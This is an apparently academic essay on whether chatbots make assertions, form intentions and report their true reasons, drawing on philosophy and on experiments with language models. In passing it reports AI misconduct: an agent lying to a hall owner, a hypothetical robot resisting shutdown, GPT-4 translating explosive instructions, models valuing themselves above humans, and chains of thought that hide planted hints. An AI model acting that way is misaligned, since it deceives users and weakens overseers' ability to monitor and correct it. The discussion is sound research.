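Schlangen argues that assertion requires commitment, and that nothing counts as a commitment unless breaking it can have consequences for the speaker. Only a person can suffer such consequences, because only a person is an individual with reasons to care for itself. A person has one body, maintains it and cannot come back once it is gone, whereas a chatbot exists in many copies that other people maintain and can restore from a backup. Schlangen calls a chatbot's claims "assertion′" (assertion prime). They may cause a hearer to believe something, but she isn't entitled to rely on them as she could on somebody's word. He also notes that anyone who accepts that assertion requires personhood, but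 thinks chatbots do assert, can conclude that chatbots are persons.

The first premise is stronger than it needs to be. On Brandom's account, listeners can penalise a speaker for a bad claim just by taking away the speaker's authority. If the forager stops treating the chatbot's word as a reason to believe anything about mushrooms, she has imposed this penalty, whether or not the chatbot minds. Butlin and Viebahn would answer that if a penalty makes no difference to the speaker, it is only a change in how others behave.

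To support the condition that lost credibility must be bad for the speaker, they describe a thermometer with a feedback button. When enough people press it to report wrong readings, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. Users keep track of its credibility and it responds to them, but surely it asserts nothing. Williams and Bayne agree, but point out that the thermometer also can't defend a reading, use language in other ways or understand what it displays. They think we would feel less sure that it asserts nothing if it had these abilities. They are right that the example can't show which of the thermometer's shortcomings keeps it from asserting anything.

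The premise that models have no interests looks the most secure, but one could object that developers retrain a model that gives bad answers, and that users abandon it. Retraining the mushroom chatbot may correct its answers, and losing users is certainly bad for the company, but we have no reason to think that either is bad for the chatbot. Retraining also responds to thousands of answers at once, and the forager has no part in it. Schlangen therefore allows that such measures provide a semblance of accountability, "but only in aggregate".

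AI agents could change this. According to Williams and Bayne, Butlin and Viebahn suggest that a system would probably have interests only if it were conscious or cared about some properties of itself or its surroundings. The second condition is easier to meet. If the hall's owner catches the reunion agent in its lie about a rival offer, he may refuse to deal with it, and it will not get the hall. Someone who thinks the agent cares whether the reunion takes place could say that losing the owner's trust is bad for it. They would have to show that the agent has a lasting goal and does more than produce the next likely step. Even then, the loss might matter only until the task was over.

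### Williams and Bayne on toddlers

Williams and Bayne agree that chatbots do not assert things in the full sense, but they think there are cases between asserting and not asserting. If you ask a toddler what she did today and she says "Zoo!", it isn't clear whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She may only half understand the word, have a hazy idea of what you know, and care little about her reputation for accuracy. But she is doing something like what her older brother does when he says that they went to the zoo. Williams and Bayne call this proto-assertion and compare it to a child's first unsteady steps, which are not quite walking.

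Williams and Bayne argue that the usual objections to chatbot assertion show at most that chatbots only partly have the features assertion requires. A text-only model has never seen anything red, but a blind person can still partly understand "red" from how others use it. Experimenters have found internal states in chatbots that behave somewhat like beliefs and intentions. Chatbots reason unreliably about what other people think, but so do children under three. On this view, Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion that chatbots meet two of three conditions for sanctions is evidence that chatbots partly meet the requirements for assertion. Williams and Bayne do not claim that chatbots resemble toddlers in other ways or that they are closer than toddlers to full assertion.

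Mitchell Green and Jan Michel object that promising, asserting and betting do not come in degrees. They have a point about the finished act, since a bookmaker cannot half accept a bet, but the abilities that go into it may still develop gradually. A more serious difficulty is that the idea of proto-assertion describes a chatbot's abilities well but does not settle how far a hearer may rely on what the chatbot says. Nobody would eat a mushroom because a toddler called it edible, and an adult is usually nearby to take responsibility for what the child says. A chatbot may understand mushrooms far better than any toddler, yet a forager who relies on it may have nobody to hold to the claim.

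### Does the company speak?

When a chatbot makes a claim, perhaps the user can hold the company that runs it to that claim. Philip Nickel, who proposed an early version of this view, described a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The girl speaks to the shopkeeper, but the father makes the request and is responsible for it. A chatbot might likewise speak on behalf of the company. This view works well where an organisation has adopted a machine's words in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department whose system issues traffic fines.

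The mushroom case is different because no one at the company meant to tell the forager anything about her mushroom. Williams and Bayne also relay a dilemma from Butlin and Viebahn. Some people who speak for others only read out a script and assert nothing themselves. Others, such as a press officer who answers questions in her own words, make their own claims about what their employer thinks and can be held to them. A chatbot does much more than read out a script. But if it is like the press officer, it needs all the abilities that its critics say it lacks, and the company is not speaking in its place.

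In *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023), Fintan Mallory proposes that people who talk with a chatbot are engaged in make-believe. They treat it as a character who can speak, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. We can then talk of assertions without supposing that anybody asserts anything. Williams and Bayne object that on this view a chatbot differs from a calculator only in being a better prop, although its abilities seem closer to a speaker's. Mallory could accept that the abilities differ and still deny that the chatbot speaks. But his account doesn't fit the forager, who isn't pretending when she asks whether the mushroom will kill her.

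Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, thinks the proxy view fails for a further reason. When I tell you that the bank is open on Sundays, I owe it to you in particular to have good grounds. Only you can complain that I misinformed you, whereas the whole community may want someone to answer for a pedestrian's death in a collision with a self-driving car. Löhr imagines a future home assistant, Alexa 2.0, which adapts to its owner over about a year. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes her an apology. Suppose instead that it agrees to turn on the oven at six and she comes home to cold food. Amazon's technicians find no fault and tell her that the assistant is still learning. Löhr says she then has a complaint but nobody to address it to, since Amazon did not make the promise and the assistant seems incapable of owing her anything.

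This leads to his dilemma. Either the machine does not speak at all, and we have no words for what it does, or we have to broaden our idea of responsibility to include the machine. He prefers the second option.

Neither part of Löhr's argument is as compelling as he suggests. His case against holding Amazon responsible depends on Alexa 2.0 changing after its owner buys it. Today's chatbots usually keep the same weights while people use them, even if they store notes about a user, so the company behind the mushroom chatbot has more control over it than Amazon has over Alexa 2.0. The company still can't foresee every sentence the chatbot will produce, but an employer can't foresee every sentence its staff will say either. We can also describe the error without claiming that the chatbot speaks, by saying that it displayed a wrong answer, as we say that a gauge showed the wrong pressure. Schlangen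 (2026) proposes a description of this kind in *Wer spricht da?*, calling a chatbot a "dream machine" that identifiable parties make, sell and operate. These parties can be responsible for supplying a dangerous product without having told the forager anything. Whether they must compensate her is a legal question.

Löhr is right that this leaves something out. If the forager wants someone to admit having misinformed her, compensation for a faulty product will not give her that. But broadening the meaning of "responsibility" will not either, unless the chatbot can do something that counts as answering to her.

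### Respect between speakers

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, starts from what a good conversation is like for both parties. By "assertion" he means passing on knowledge by giving one's word as part of a joint inquiry. He argues that in the best cases the speaker takes the hearer's goal into account and acts accordingly, which he calls discursive respect. A person who receives such respect ought to return it, because otherwise she would be taking advantage of someone who is doing his share. He imagines asking a lost-looking stranger at a station whether she needs help, then telling her, as she begins to explain, that he was only curious and wishing her luck, which would give her fair grounds to complain.

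A user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is halfway through its answer owes it no apology. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for her, because if it had, she would have owed it respect in return. He infers that chatbots are not cooperative speakers and cannot make assertions in his sense of the term. He adds that they may not understand what it is for a sentence to be true. Someone who understands truth knows that it should govern what she tells others, just as a chess player who understands winning knows that she should avoid losing moves.

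An advantage of the argument is that it doesn't depend on whether chatbots have beliefs. But it moves too quickly from what we owe a chatbot to what the chatbot does. Almotahari defines respect as a disposition to weigh something properly and act on it. A chatbot might have such a disposition towards a user's goal and still have no claim on her, because her leaving doesn't harm it. He himself suggests that we owe discursive respect only to beings whom disrespect can harm. If so, the example of the closed tab shows that the chatbot is not vulnerable in this way, but not whether it was trying to help her. Almotahari replies that a disposition that creates no obligation is not the one that makes human conversation work. The disagreement is then about whether cooperation requires vulnerability on both sides. He makes an exception for young children and some disabled people, with whom he thinks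 we converse differently, so he too allows that speakers can pass on knowledge outside the ideal case.

### Saying sorry

Chatbots often apologise. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D’Cruz (2025) told Microsoft's Copilot that one of its earlier answers had cost them $130. Copilot said that it was really sorry and that their trust was important to it, and only then asked what the topic had been.

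Magnus and colleagues compare such replies to the recorded apology that a bank plays to callers on hold. At the other extreme is what the philosopher Nick Smith calls a categorical apology, which has twelve features. In such an apology the speaker acknowledges the facts, accepts responsibility for the wrong, regrets it, and resolves not to repeat it, among other things. Magnus and colleagues do not treat these features as necessary for every apology. They argue separately that chatbots cannot apologise even if they can assert things. Apologising means doing something to repair a relationship, which requires a certain social standing and beliefs about oneself. A chatbot doesn't acquire such beliefs by repeating other people's sentences with "I" in them.

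Magnus and colleagues also argue that make-believe is less useful for apologies than for assertions. Someone who tells you to look above Orion's belt draws on a story about a hunter, but the story helps you find a real part of the sky. Treating the chatbot's words about mushrooms as a claim may likewise help the forager learn about mushrooms. If she treats its "I'm sorry" as an apology, she learns only about an imaginary speaker. They allow an exception for a chatbot that apologised more for worse mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, because its apologies would carry information.

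A chatbot that could not have feelings might still say sorry on behalf of a company, as a receptionist does for a late doctor. An apology also requires resolving not to repeat the wrong, which is harder for the chatbot. If it tells the forager that it will be more careful with white mushrooms but keeps no record of the conversation, it has no way to keep its word.

### Persons as those who can commit themselves

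Philip Pettit made this ability to keep one's word central to what a person is. In *The Birth of Ethics* (2018), he distinguished three ways of telling others about one's own mind: reporting, avowing and promising. Suppose a man says he intends to help a friend move house on Saturday, and then doesn't turn up. If he was only reporting his intention, as he might report somebody else's, he can say that he misread his own mind or that he changed it. If he avowed the intention, he can still say that he changed his mind, but not that he misread it, because he spoke as someone whose mind was his to make up. If he promised to come, he can use neither excuse. People have a reason to speak in these more binding ways, because others trust speakers who stand to lose something by breaking their word. For Pettit, persons are beings who can make such commitments to one another and live up to them.

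A being of this kind need not be human. In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Pettit argue that an organisation can be a person, because what matters is whether it can take on obligations, not what it is made of. But an organisation can commit itself only if its claims hang together, and a simple vote may not achieve this. Suppose a mushroom society sells a basket only if its mushrooms are of an edible species and come from clean ground. Three members vote:

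| | Edible species? | Clean ground? | Safe to sell? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Clara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each member's views are consistent, the majority views conflict with one another. A grower who asks why the society rejected his basket can't get a coherent reason from it, since it accepts both conditions for selling and refuses to sell. To be consistent, the society has to overrule at least one majority view, and it may end up with a view that most of its members do not hold. List and Pettit think this gives a group a mind of its own in a modest but real sense.

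Language models have a similar problem, since their training text comes from many people who disagree. A chatbot that repeats the most common answer to each question may contradict itself, as the society did. It would need some way to notice the conflict and use one of its claims to correct another. The comparison with groups also weakens the argument that a speaker must be an organism, because a company has no body or feelings of its own. Schlangen replies that a company's legal personhood always leads back to human beings who bear responsibility. This is a real difference, since a chatbot has no members who could feel ashamed of what it said.

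Jürgen Habermas also explained communication through what speakers must be ready to justify. As Monti (2026) presents his account in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, anyone who speaks in order to reach an understanding makes three claims at once: that what she says is true, that it is right for her to say it in this relationship, and that she is sincere. The forager could dispute any of these claims by doubting that the mushroom is edible, objecting that a chatbot should not give such advice, or asking whether the chatbot means what it says.

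Monti argues that chatbots cannot properly claim that what they say is true, right or sincere. They have no experience of the world against which to check whether a statement is true. Rightness depends on relations between equals who share a social life, and sincerity depends on an inner life that the speaker's actions can bear out. Monti therefore calls chatbots linguistic machines, which perform well in conversation without full communicative competence. Their explanations would be closer to what people expect of one another if they could show which training sources had influenced an answer.

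His point about truth is weaker for systems that look at photographs, run programs and search for evidence. Sincerity is harder to assess, but Habermas's test lets us check whether an agent's actions fit its words, for example whether an agent that says it will check a booking tomorrow does so. If it repeatedly fails to, we have grounds for calling its words empty, though the test does not settle whether it has an inner life. Rightness may be the hardest problem, because improving the machine does not by itself make it anyone's equal.

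### Memory, identity and something to lose

A machine would first need a memory that lasts beyond one conversation before anyone could hold it to its word. The mushroom chatbot would have to stand by its withdrawal when another forager sends a similar photograph, and recognise the first forager when she comes back to complain. Some of this memory could be stored outside the chatbot. People remain bound by promises they forget, and a diary or a witness can remind them. A shared record that the chatbot reliably consulted might serve the same purpose, and it would also let others check what the chatbot had said.

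It would also have to stay clear who made the claim, even after the developers replace the model. A company stays the same party to a contract when its whole staff changes, because the new staff accept what their predecessors signed. A new model could in principle take over an old one's commitments in the same way, but its developers would have to build it to honour them, and users would need to know that they had.

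Engineers could probably provide both of these, but giving the machine something to lose would be much harder. An operator might put down a deposit for an agent and deduct from it each time the agent made a false claim. If the operator simply tops up the deposit, the operator bears the loss. If the agent needs the money to finish its task and becomes more careful about what it says, the penalty has at least affected the agent itself. On Brandom's account, that might be enough. Butlin and Viebahn would still ask whether the agent cared about the money or anything it could buy.

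## Experiments on goals and plans inside language models

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) bases a formal definition of intention on whether an agent would still act the same way if the result were already secured, and tries the definition out on a language model. Suppose the reunion agent is haggling over the price of the hall when its user writes that a friend has lent them another one for free. An agent that wanted a cheap place for the reunion should now stop haggling. If it carries on, it wanted something else.

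### What Bob wanted from the fire

The definition covers the intention with which someone acts, as when Alice waters her plants to make them grow. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to cause the same outcome. If Alice's plants were going to grow anyway, she would not water them.

In another of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car, which it does. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to Bob, the loss of the garage is worth −4, and the loss of the car, which he slightly regrets, is worth −1. Setting the fire is then worth 10 − 4 − 1 = 5 to him, while leaving the garage alone is worth 0. We can then work out what leaving the garage alone would be worth if some of the fire's results were guaranteed in advance.

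| Results that will happen anyway | Value of leaving the garage alone | As good as the fire (5)? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| The payout | 10 | Yes |
| The destruction of the car | −1 | No |
| Both | 10 − 1 = 9 | Yes |

Bob intended to collect the insurance, because he would not want the fire if the money were coming anyway. He did not intend to destroy the car, because he would still want the fire if the car were doomed. (Lawyers sometimes count a nearly certain side effect as intended in an indirect sense, which this definition leaves out.) The last row shows why the definition needs a further condition. Guaranteeing both results would stop Bob, but the payout does all the work, so a set of outcomes counts only if no smaller part of it would be enough. If π is what the agent does, π̂ the alternative, U the agent's utility and Y such a set of outcomes, the condition is:

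E[U | π] ≤ E[U | π̂, with Y fixed as π would have left it]

Sets of outcomes are necessary because people often act for several reasons at once. Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and no single reason would be enough. If each benefit is worth 3 to her and the donation costs 4, donating is worth 3 + 3 + 3 − 4 = 5. Keeping her money would be worth only 3 if she were sure to get one of the benefits anyway, but 6 if she were sure to get any two. Each benefit therefore belongs to a pair that would stop her from donating if it were guaranteed, so she intends all three. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list, but she doesn't intend that, because it is worth nothing to her and so belongs to no such pair.

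The definition also counts the means to an end as intended. A robot that has to fetch coffee intends to get the beans and to resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it finishes, because it would skip either step if the coffee were guaranteed without that step.

What an agent intends depends on what it believes about the situation. Suppose Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him, and he is so nervous that he runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis took the pedestrian for somebody else, so he did not intend to kill his uncle by running him over. The definition is less helpful with Davidson's climber, who knew what would happen if he let go of the rope. To get that case right, we must already know that he did not choose to loosen his grip, because the definition takes the agent's choices as given.

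### Aspirin, bananas and explosives

Researchers can't directly observe what a language model believes about its situation, so Ward and colleagues also give a version of the definition that needs only behaviour. The tester fixes an outcome so that the system's actions can't affect it, then checks whether the system acts differently. They prove that this version agrees with the original for an ideal system. Such a system always does what it judges best, however the tester changes the situation, and departs from its usual behaviour only to do strictly better. They argue that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, is close enough to this ideal for the test to be useful.

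When a user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, it told him to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When it was also told that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 advised chewing an aspirin. By the behavioural definition of intention, this change is evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get help.

In another test, Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". When the user asked what to have for breakfast, it hinted at a long yellow fruit. If the user had already suggested a banana, it agreed and dropped the subject, but if he suggested an apple, it went on hinting. The researchers then told it that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered him towards "monkey" first and changed its aim once he had said it, as one would expect if "monkey" was a means to "banana".

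These are single demonstrations, and Ward and colleagues judged for themselves whether a reply had changed in meaning. In one that went wrong, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make C-4. Under a literal reading of the test, GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make it. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or it may have recognised them all along, and the word "C-4" led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. The added sentence was meant to fix one outcome, but it also changed the information the model was responding to. The same could be true of mentioning the ambulance, which makes a message about aspirin read like a different kind of conversation.

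The test is also easy to pass. A thermostat stops heating when somebody else warms the room, so by this test it intends the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the behavioural definition covers a very broad range of systems, and say that it suits a system better the more closely the system resembles a rational agent. The test is more useful for finding out which of several goals a system has. They apply it to a program that learned to play a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end, so it looked as if the program was after the coin. When experimenters put the coin directly in front of the program, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end.

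### A rhyme chosen before the line

Tests of behaviour cannot easily show whether a model settled on an outcome before it started to write or reached it word by word. Researchers can look inside the network for a pattern of activity that predicts later output. But Millière and Buckner warn that a network may contain information that never affects its output, so researchers also have to change the pattern and see whether the output changes. For instance, when experimenters erased a model's information about whether a noun was singular or plural, the model got worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

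In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, plans a rhyme in advance or looks for one only at the last word of the line. They gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers examined the model using a second network, which they had trained to break the model's activity down into parts people can interpret. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, they found activity that stood for "rabbit" and "habit".

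When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote, "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison with "like" disappeared too, so the planned word had shaped the middle of the line as well as its end. The researchers could also insert a word that did not rhyme. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", the model had ended its line on "night", but with "green" inserted it wrote, "Upon the meadow's verdant green". When they inserted "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word in 70 per cent of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model does not always plan or because their method missed some of the plans.

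Outsiders cannot repeat the experiment because Anthropic does not release the model. In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a simpler one on 23 models that anyone can download, ranging from about 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. To steer a model from rhymes with "sick" to rhymes with "pain", they averaged its activity at the end of many lines with each rhyme, subtracted the "sick" average from the "pain" average and multiplied the difference by 1.5. They added the result at a single token near the end of the first line, then let the model write the second line without further changes. Except for the models that were worst at rhyming, the steered models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

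Maar and colleagues also tested whether the models had prepared for the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, leaving fragments such as "And stood for years, enduring every", and had the model fill in the missing word. Even with no rhyme to match, it produced the original rhyming word more often than chance, so the middle of the line must already have been leading up to that word. The models prepared for answers to questions in a similar way. When Maar and colleagues steered a model from an answer like "eye" to one like "heart", it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often, although the article comes before the noun.

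In one of the models, Gemma 2 9B, they traced much of the effect of steering to two small components that use information from the end of the first line while the model writes the second. Changing only these two reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of that effect in the four couplets they analysed.

The steering may have changed the models' record of the line they had just read, and not a plan for the next one. Most of the models responded reliably only when Maar and colleagues steered them at the last word of the first line, which may have made them process "sick" as though it had been "pain". The models would still have used that record to prepare their rhyme, as the test with the deleted words shows, but a record is closer to a belief than to an intention. This reading does not work for the Anthropic experiment, because neither "rabbit" nor "green" occurs in the lines the model had read.

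### Williams's five marks

The philosopher Iwan Williams, who compared chatbots to toddlers with Bayne, asks how much such states have in common with human intentions. He lists five typical marks of an intention in *Intention-Like Representations in Language Models?* and explains them in the AITEC Philosophy Podcast interview *Iwan Williams*. He draws partly on Bratman's theory of planning and does not present the marks as an agreed definition.

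Besides the planned rhymes, he considers what Eric Todd and colleagues call function vectors. If you give a language model the words "rich, poor, young, old, up", it will probably continue with "down". Todd and colleagues found a pattern of activity that represents the task of finding opposites. When they inserted it into a model given only the word "common", the model produced "rare". Other patterns represent other tasks, such as translating English words into Spanish.

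| Mark | Example in a person | Williams's verdict on the two kinds of state |
|---|---|---|
| Directive function: it serves to change the world and not to describe it | Intending to put beer in the fridge, as against believing there is some | Some evidence for both, with complications |
| Distality: it can concern the far future | Intending to retire in one's sixties | Fairly strong, but it is unclear how far ahead the states reach |
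| Abstraction: it can leave details open | Intending to find a well-paid job | Fairly strong, but it is unclear how abstract they get |
| Commitment: it settles the matter and resists reconsideration | Choosing the chocolate cake over the diet | The weakest point |
| Planning: it calls for means and limits other intentions | Buying tickets for next summer's holiday | Fairly strong for the rhymes |

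The "rabbit" state helps cause the word "rabbit", but directing the model to write that word may not be the state's function. A heart causes a thumping noise, but its function is only to pump blood, because hearts evolved for that. In pretraining, a model predicts words that somebody else has written and directs nothing, so its ability to steer a line of its own could be a by-product. Williams thinks, however, that models also trained by generating text may have states whose proper function is directive. A model also processes the whole prompt before it writes anything, and a state that becomes active during that processing may only describe what the prompt is about.

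Ward (2026), a different Ward from the one in the garage fire case, argues that directive states help us explain how a system reaches a particular outcome even when conditions vary. The planned rhymes seem to fit this account well. With "green" inserted, the model reached the same last word after lines about moonlight, rain and bookshelves, though it had to find a different route each time.

Williams's more serious doubt is about commitment. At the end of the carrot line, the states for "rabbit" and "habit" are both active, and both influence the next line. In ten runs of the model, that line might end in "rabbit" seven times. Intentions, unlike desires, should rule out their rivals, so Williams concludes that these states bias the model towards an outcome without committing it to one. He accepts that researchers may yet find another state that settles the outcome, but he suspects the problem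 is more fundamental, because these networks always have many such states active at once.

He seems right about the moment at the line break. But the line might become settled as the model writes it, just as a person who only leans towards a holiday in Denmark in January may have booked the flight by March. After "His hunger was like a starving", the line can hardly end with "habit". To find out when the ending becomes settled, researchers could insert the rival word at each later point in the line and see when it stops having any effect. The Anthropic researchers tried something similar in one poem, and their change made a difference only at the line break. That could mean that the choice was fixed from then on, or only that the network no longer used that particular state.

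Williams thinks the states may be borderline cases, like intentions in some respects and unlike them in others, and he does not give a yes or no answer to the question in his title. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes a stricter rule, which counts a state as a belief, a desire or an intention only if it has the typical features of exactly one of them. Under this rule, the planned rhyme would presumably not count as an intention, because its commitment is weak. It would also be odd to call it a desire, since the model has shown no sign of wanting to write about rabbits.

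*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* found that models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have inserted into their activity. But "green" could redirect the line whether or not the model detected it, so none of this depends on the model being aware of the state.

### Preferences that hold and preferences that shift

To look for goals that last longer than the one line of a planned rhyme, researchers can ask a model what it prefers repeatedly, in separate conversations. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues did this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They had models choose between pairs of outcomes described in words, then tried to give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the model would usually choose the outcome with the higher number. This works badly if a model's preferences are circular, for example if it prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water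 to tea. The choices of current models were quite coherent, and those of larger models were more so. Some choices were also alarming, because in certain cases a model valued itself above human beings.

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that the cultural preferences leading models express vary greatly with the format of the questions. They argued that evaluators who ignore this may mistake an effect of their questionnaire for a property of the model.

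Both results can be true. Suppose a chatbot recommends keeping one's savings nine times out of ten when that option comes first in the question, and five times out of ten when it comes second. Averaged over both orders, it recommends this 70 per cent of the time, and that average may be consistent with its others. Yet the advice a woman gets about her car loan depends heavily on which option she mentions first. A coherent set of averages is some evidence of the stable dispositions that Goldstein and Levinstein were looking for, but it does not show that a settled preference lies behind each answer.

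Questionnaires also test only what a model writes about its choices. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent that had to reach a goal on a grid. They compared its moves with the best possible ones on grids with different sizes and obstacles, and also examined its internal representations. Finding a way round new obstacles is better evidence that an agent has a goal than only writing that it wants to reach it. But Arghal and colleagues point out that there is still no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems.

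The goal on the grid came from the experimenters, just as the goal of hinting at bananas came from GPT-4's instructions. Critics who think that a machine's aboutness is always derived will say that all its goals come from outside in this way. Experiments can still test a more modest difference, between goals that depend on a prompt and goals that come from training. GPT-4 presumably stops hinting at bananas once the instruction is deleted. Nobody had to tell it to send a man with chest pains to hospital, so that tendency came from its training. A goal belongs to the system more fully if it appears without a prompt and persists when people try to talk the system out of it. Even then, the goal may not matter to the system in the sense that Barandiaran and Almendros require.

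Tendencies from training last from one conversation to the next, but specific plans like the one for "rabbit" exist only in the network's activity while it writes. A human intention, such as the woman's plan to visit her brother in June, can be both specific and lasting. A chatbot that would recommend the same holiday whenever anyone asked has a lasting tendency, but it has not decided to take that holiday.

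An AI agent with a memory might have decided something in this sense, and researchers could test this by interrupting it. They could let the agent book a hall for Saturday, end the session, and start a new one in which it has its notes but not the earlier conversation. They could then offer it a cheaper caterer who is free only on Sunday. If the agent turns the caterer down because the hall is booked for Saturday, its earlier decision is still ruling out conflicting plans. They could also delete the booking from the notes and see whether the agent still follows any part of the plan.

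## Experiments that ask models for their reasons

An easier way to find out why the reunion agent turned down the cheaper caterer would be to ask it. It might answer that the hall is booked for Saturday. That would be a good reason, but as Davidson pointed out, someone can have a good reason for doing something and still do it for a different reason. To check the answer, an experimenter has to know independently why the agent made its decision, and the simplest way is to set up the cause in advance. Psychologists ran experiments like this on people decades before they were possible with chatbots.

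### Stockings and photographs

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported asking passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. When asked why, nobody mentioned the position, and nearly everybody denied that it could have mattered. In another experiment, memorising pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon" made people more likely to name Tide when later asked for a detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

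Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often can't observe what caused their choices. They infer a plausible cause, much as a stranger would, and may be no more accurate than the stranger.

The stocking experiment is weaker evidence about reasons than it seems, however. Position influenced the shoppers, but none of them treated it as a point in a pair's favour. If being on the right somehow made the last pair feel softer, a shopper who said she chose it for its softness would have given her motivating reason correctly. She just would not have known why it felt softer.

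That defence does not apply to an experiment by Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005). They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a card trick to hand over the other photograph. Participants noticed at once in only 13 per cent of these rounds. Including everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raises the detection rate to no more than 26 per cent. In the other rounds, participants explained why they had chosen a face they had just rejected. One man said he liked earrings, but the woman he had picked wasn't wearing any.

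So a false answer to "Why?" does not show that the speaker had no reason. The man presumably liked something about the first woman's face, even if he could no longer say what. People can also give their reasons accurately. Someone who says she took an umbrella because it was raining would usually have left it at home on a dry day.

### Planted hints

Miles Turpin and colleagues brought the method to language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they gave a model several worked examples in which the right answer was always (A), then asked it a new question. The model tended to choose (A) again, and its chain of thought gave reasons for that answer without mentioning the pattern. The results were similar when the prompt suggested an answer.

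In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied this to reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. If the model switched to the answer in the hint, they took the hint to have influenced it and checked whether its chain of thought acknowledged this. The faithfulness rate, which is the share of these switches where the chain of thought acknowledged the hint, was 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so their omissions were not due to brevity.

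Richard Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the experiment with 12 models that anyone can download or use, and 498 questions. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Their faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size made little difference. The kind of hint made a large one:

| What the hint told the model | How often its chain of thought acknowledged the hint |
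|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| A tag attached to the question gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone found this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. For the figures in the table, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young also used a method that began by searching for telltale words, which counted the models as acknowledging the professor 97.3 per cent of the time. A chain of thought that mentions the professor and then argues for her answer on other grounds would pass the word search, but mentioning a consideration is different from giving it as one's reason. The man with the hoover, for example, could have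 mentioned his sister's allergy and still hidden his spite.

The choice of standard may also explain part of the gap between the two results for DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged hints 74.8 per cent of the time in Young's experiment. Young adds that his hints were blunter and that the model may have changed in the meantime. Another source of error in both experiments is that a model unsure of a hard question may give a different answer on a second attempt anyway. If the new answer matches the hint only by chance, there is no influence for the model to acknowledge.

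Users often see only the final answer. Young searched the chains of thought and the final answers for words that might reveal a hint's influence, and found them in about 87.5 per cent of the chains and 28.6 per cent of the answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. Young suggests that the models recognise the influence and suppress it. His evidence does not establish this, because the models had to select one option, and a short answer leaves out most of what came before it. Still, a woman who reads only the advice about her loan would not learn that a hint had shaped it.

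Models sometimes give unfaithful explanations even without artificial, planted hints. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that require opposite answers, with a different argument each time. Reasoning models did this less than others, but they were not entirely faithful.

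### Rough work

METR, an organisation that tests the abilities of AI models, thinks that researchers expect too much of the chain of thought. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. The hints in Anthropic's experiments were so simple that a model didn't need to write anything down to use them. METR therefore devised harder hints. One was an email about a brainteaser, and to get the answer from it the model had to solve the brainteaser and add 4.

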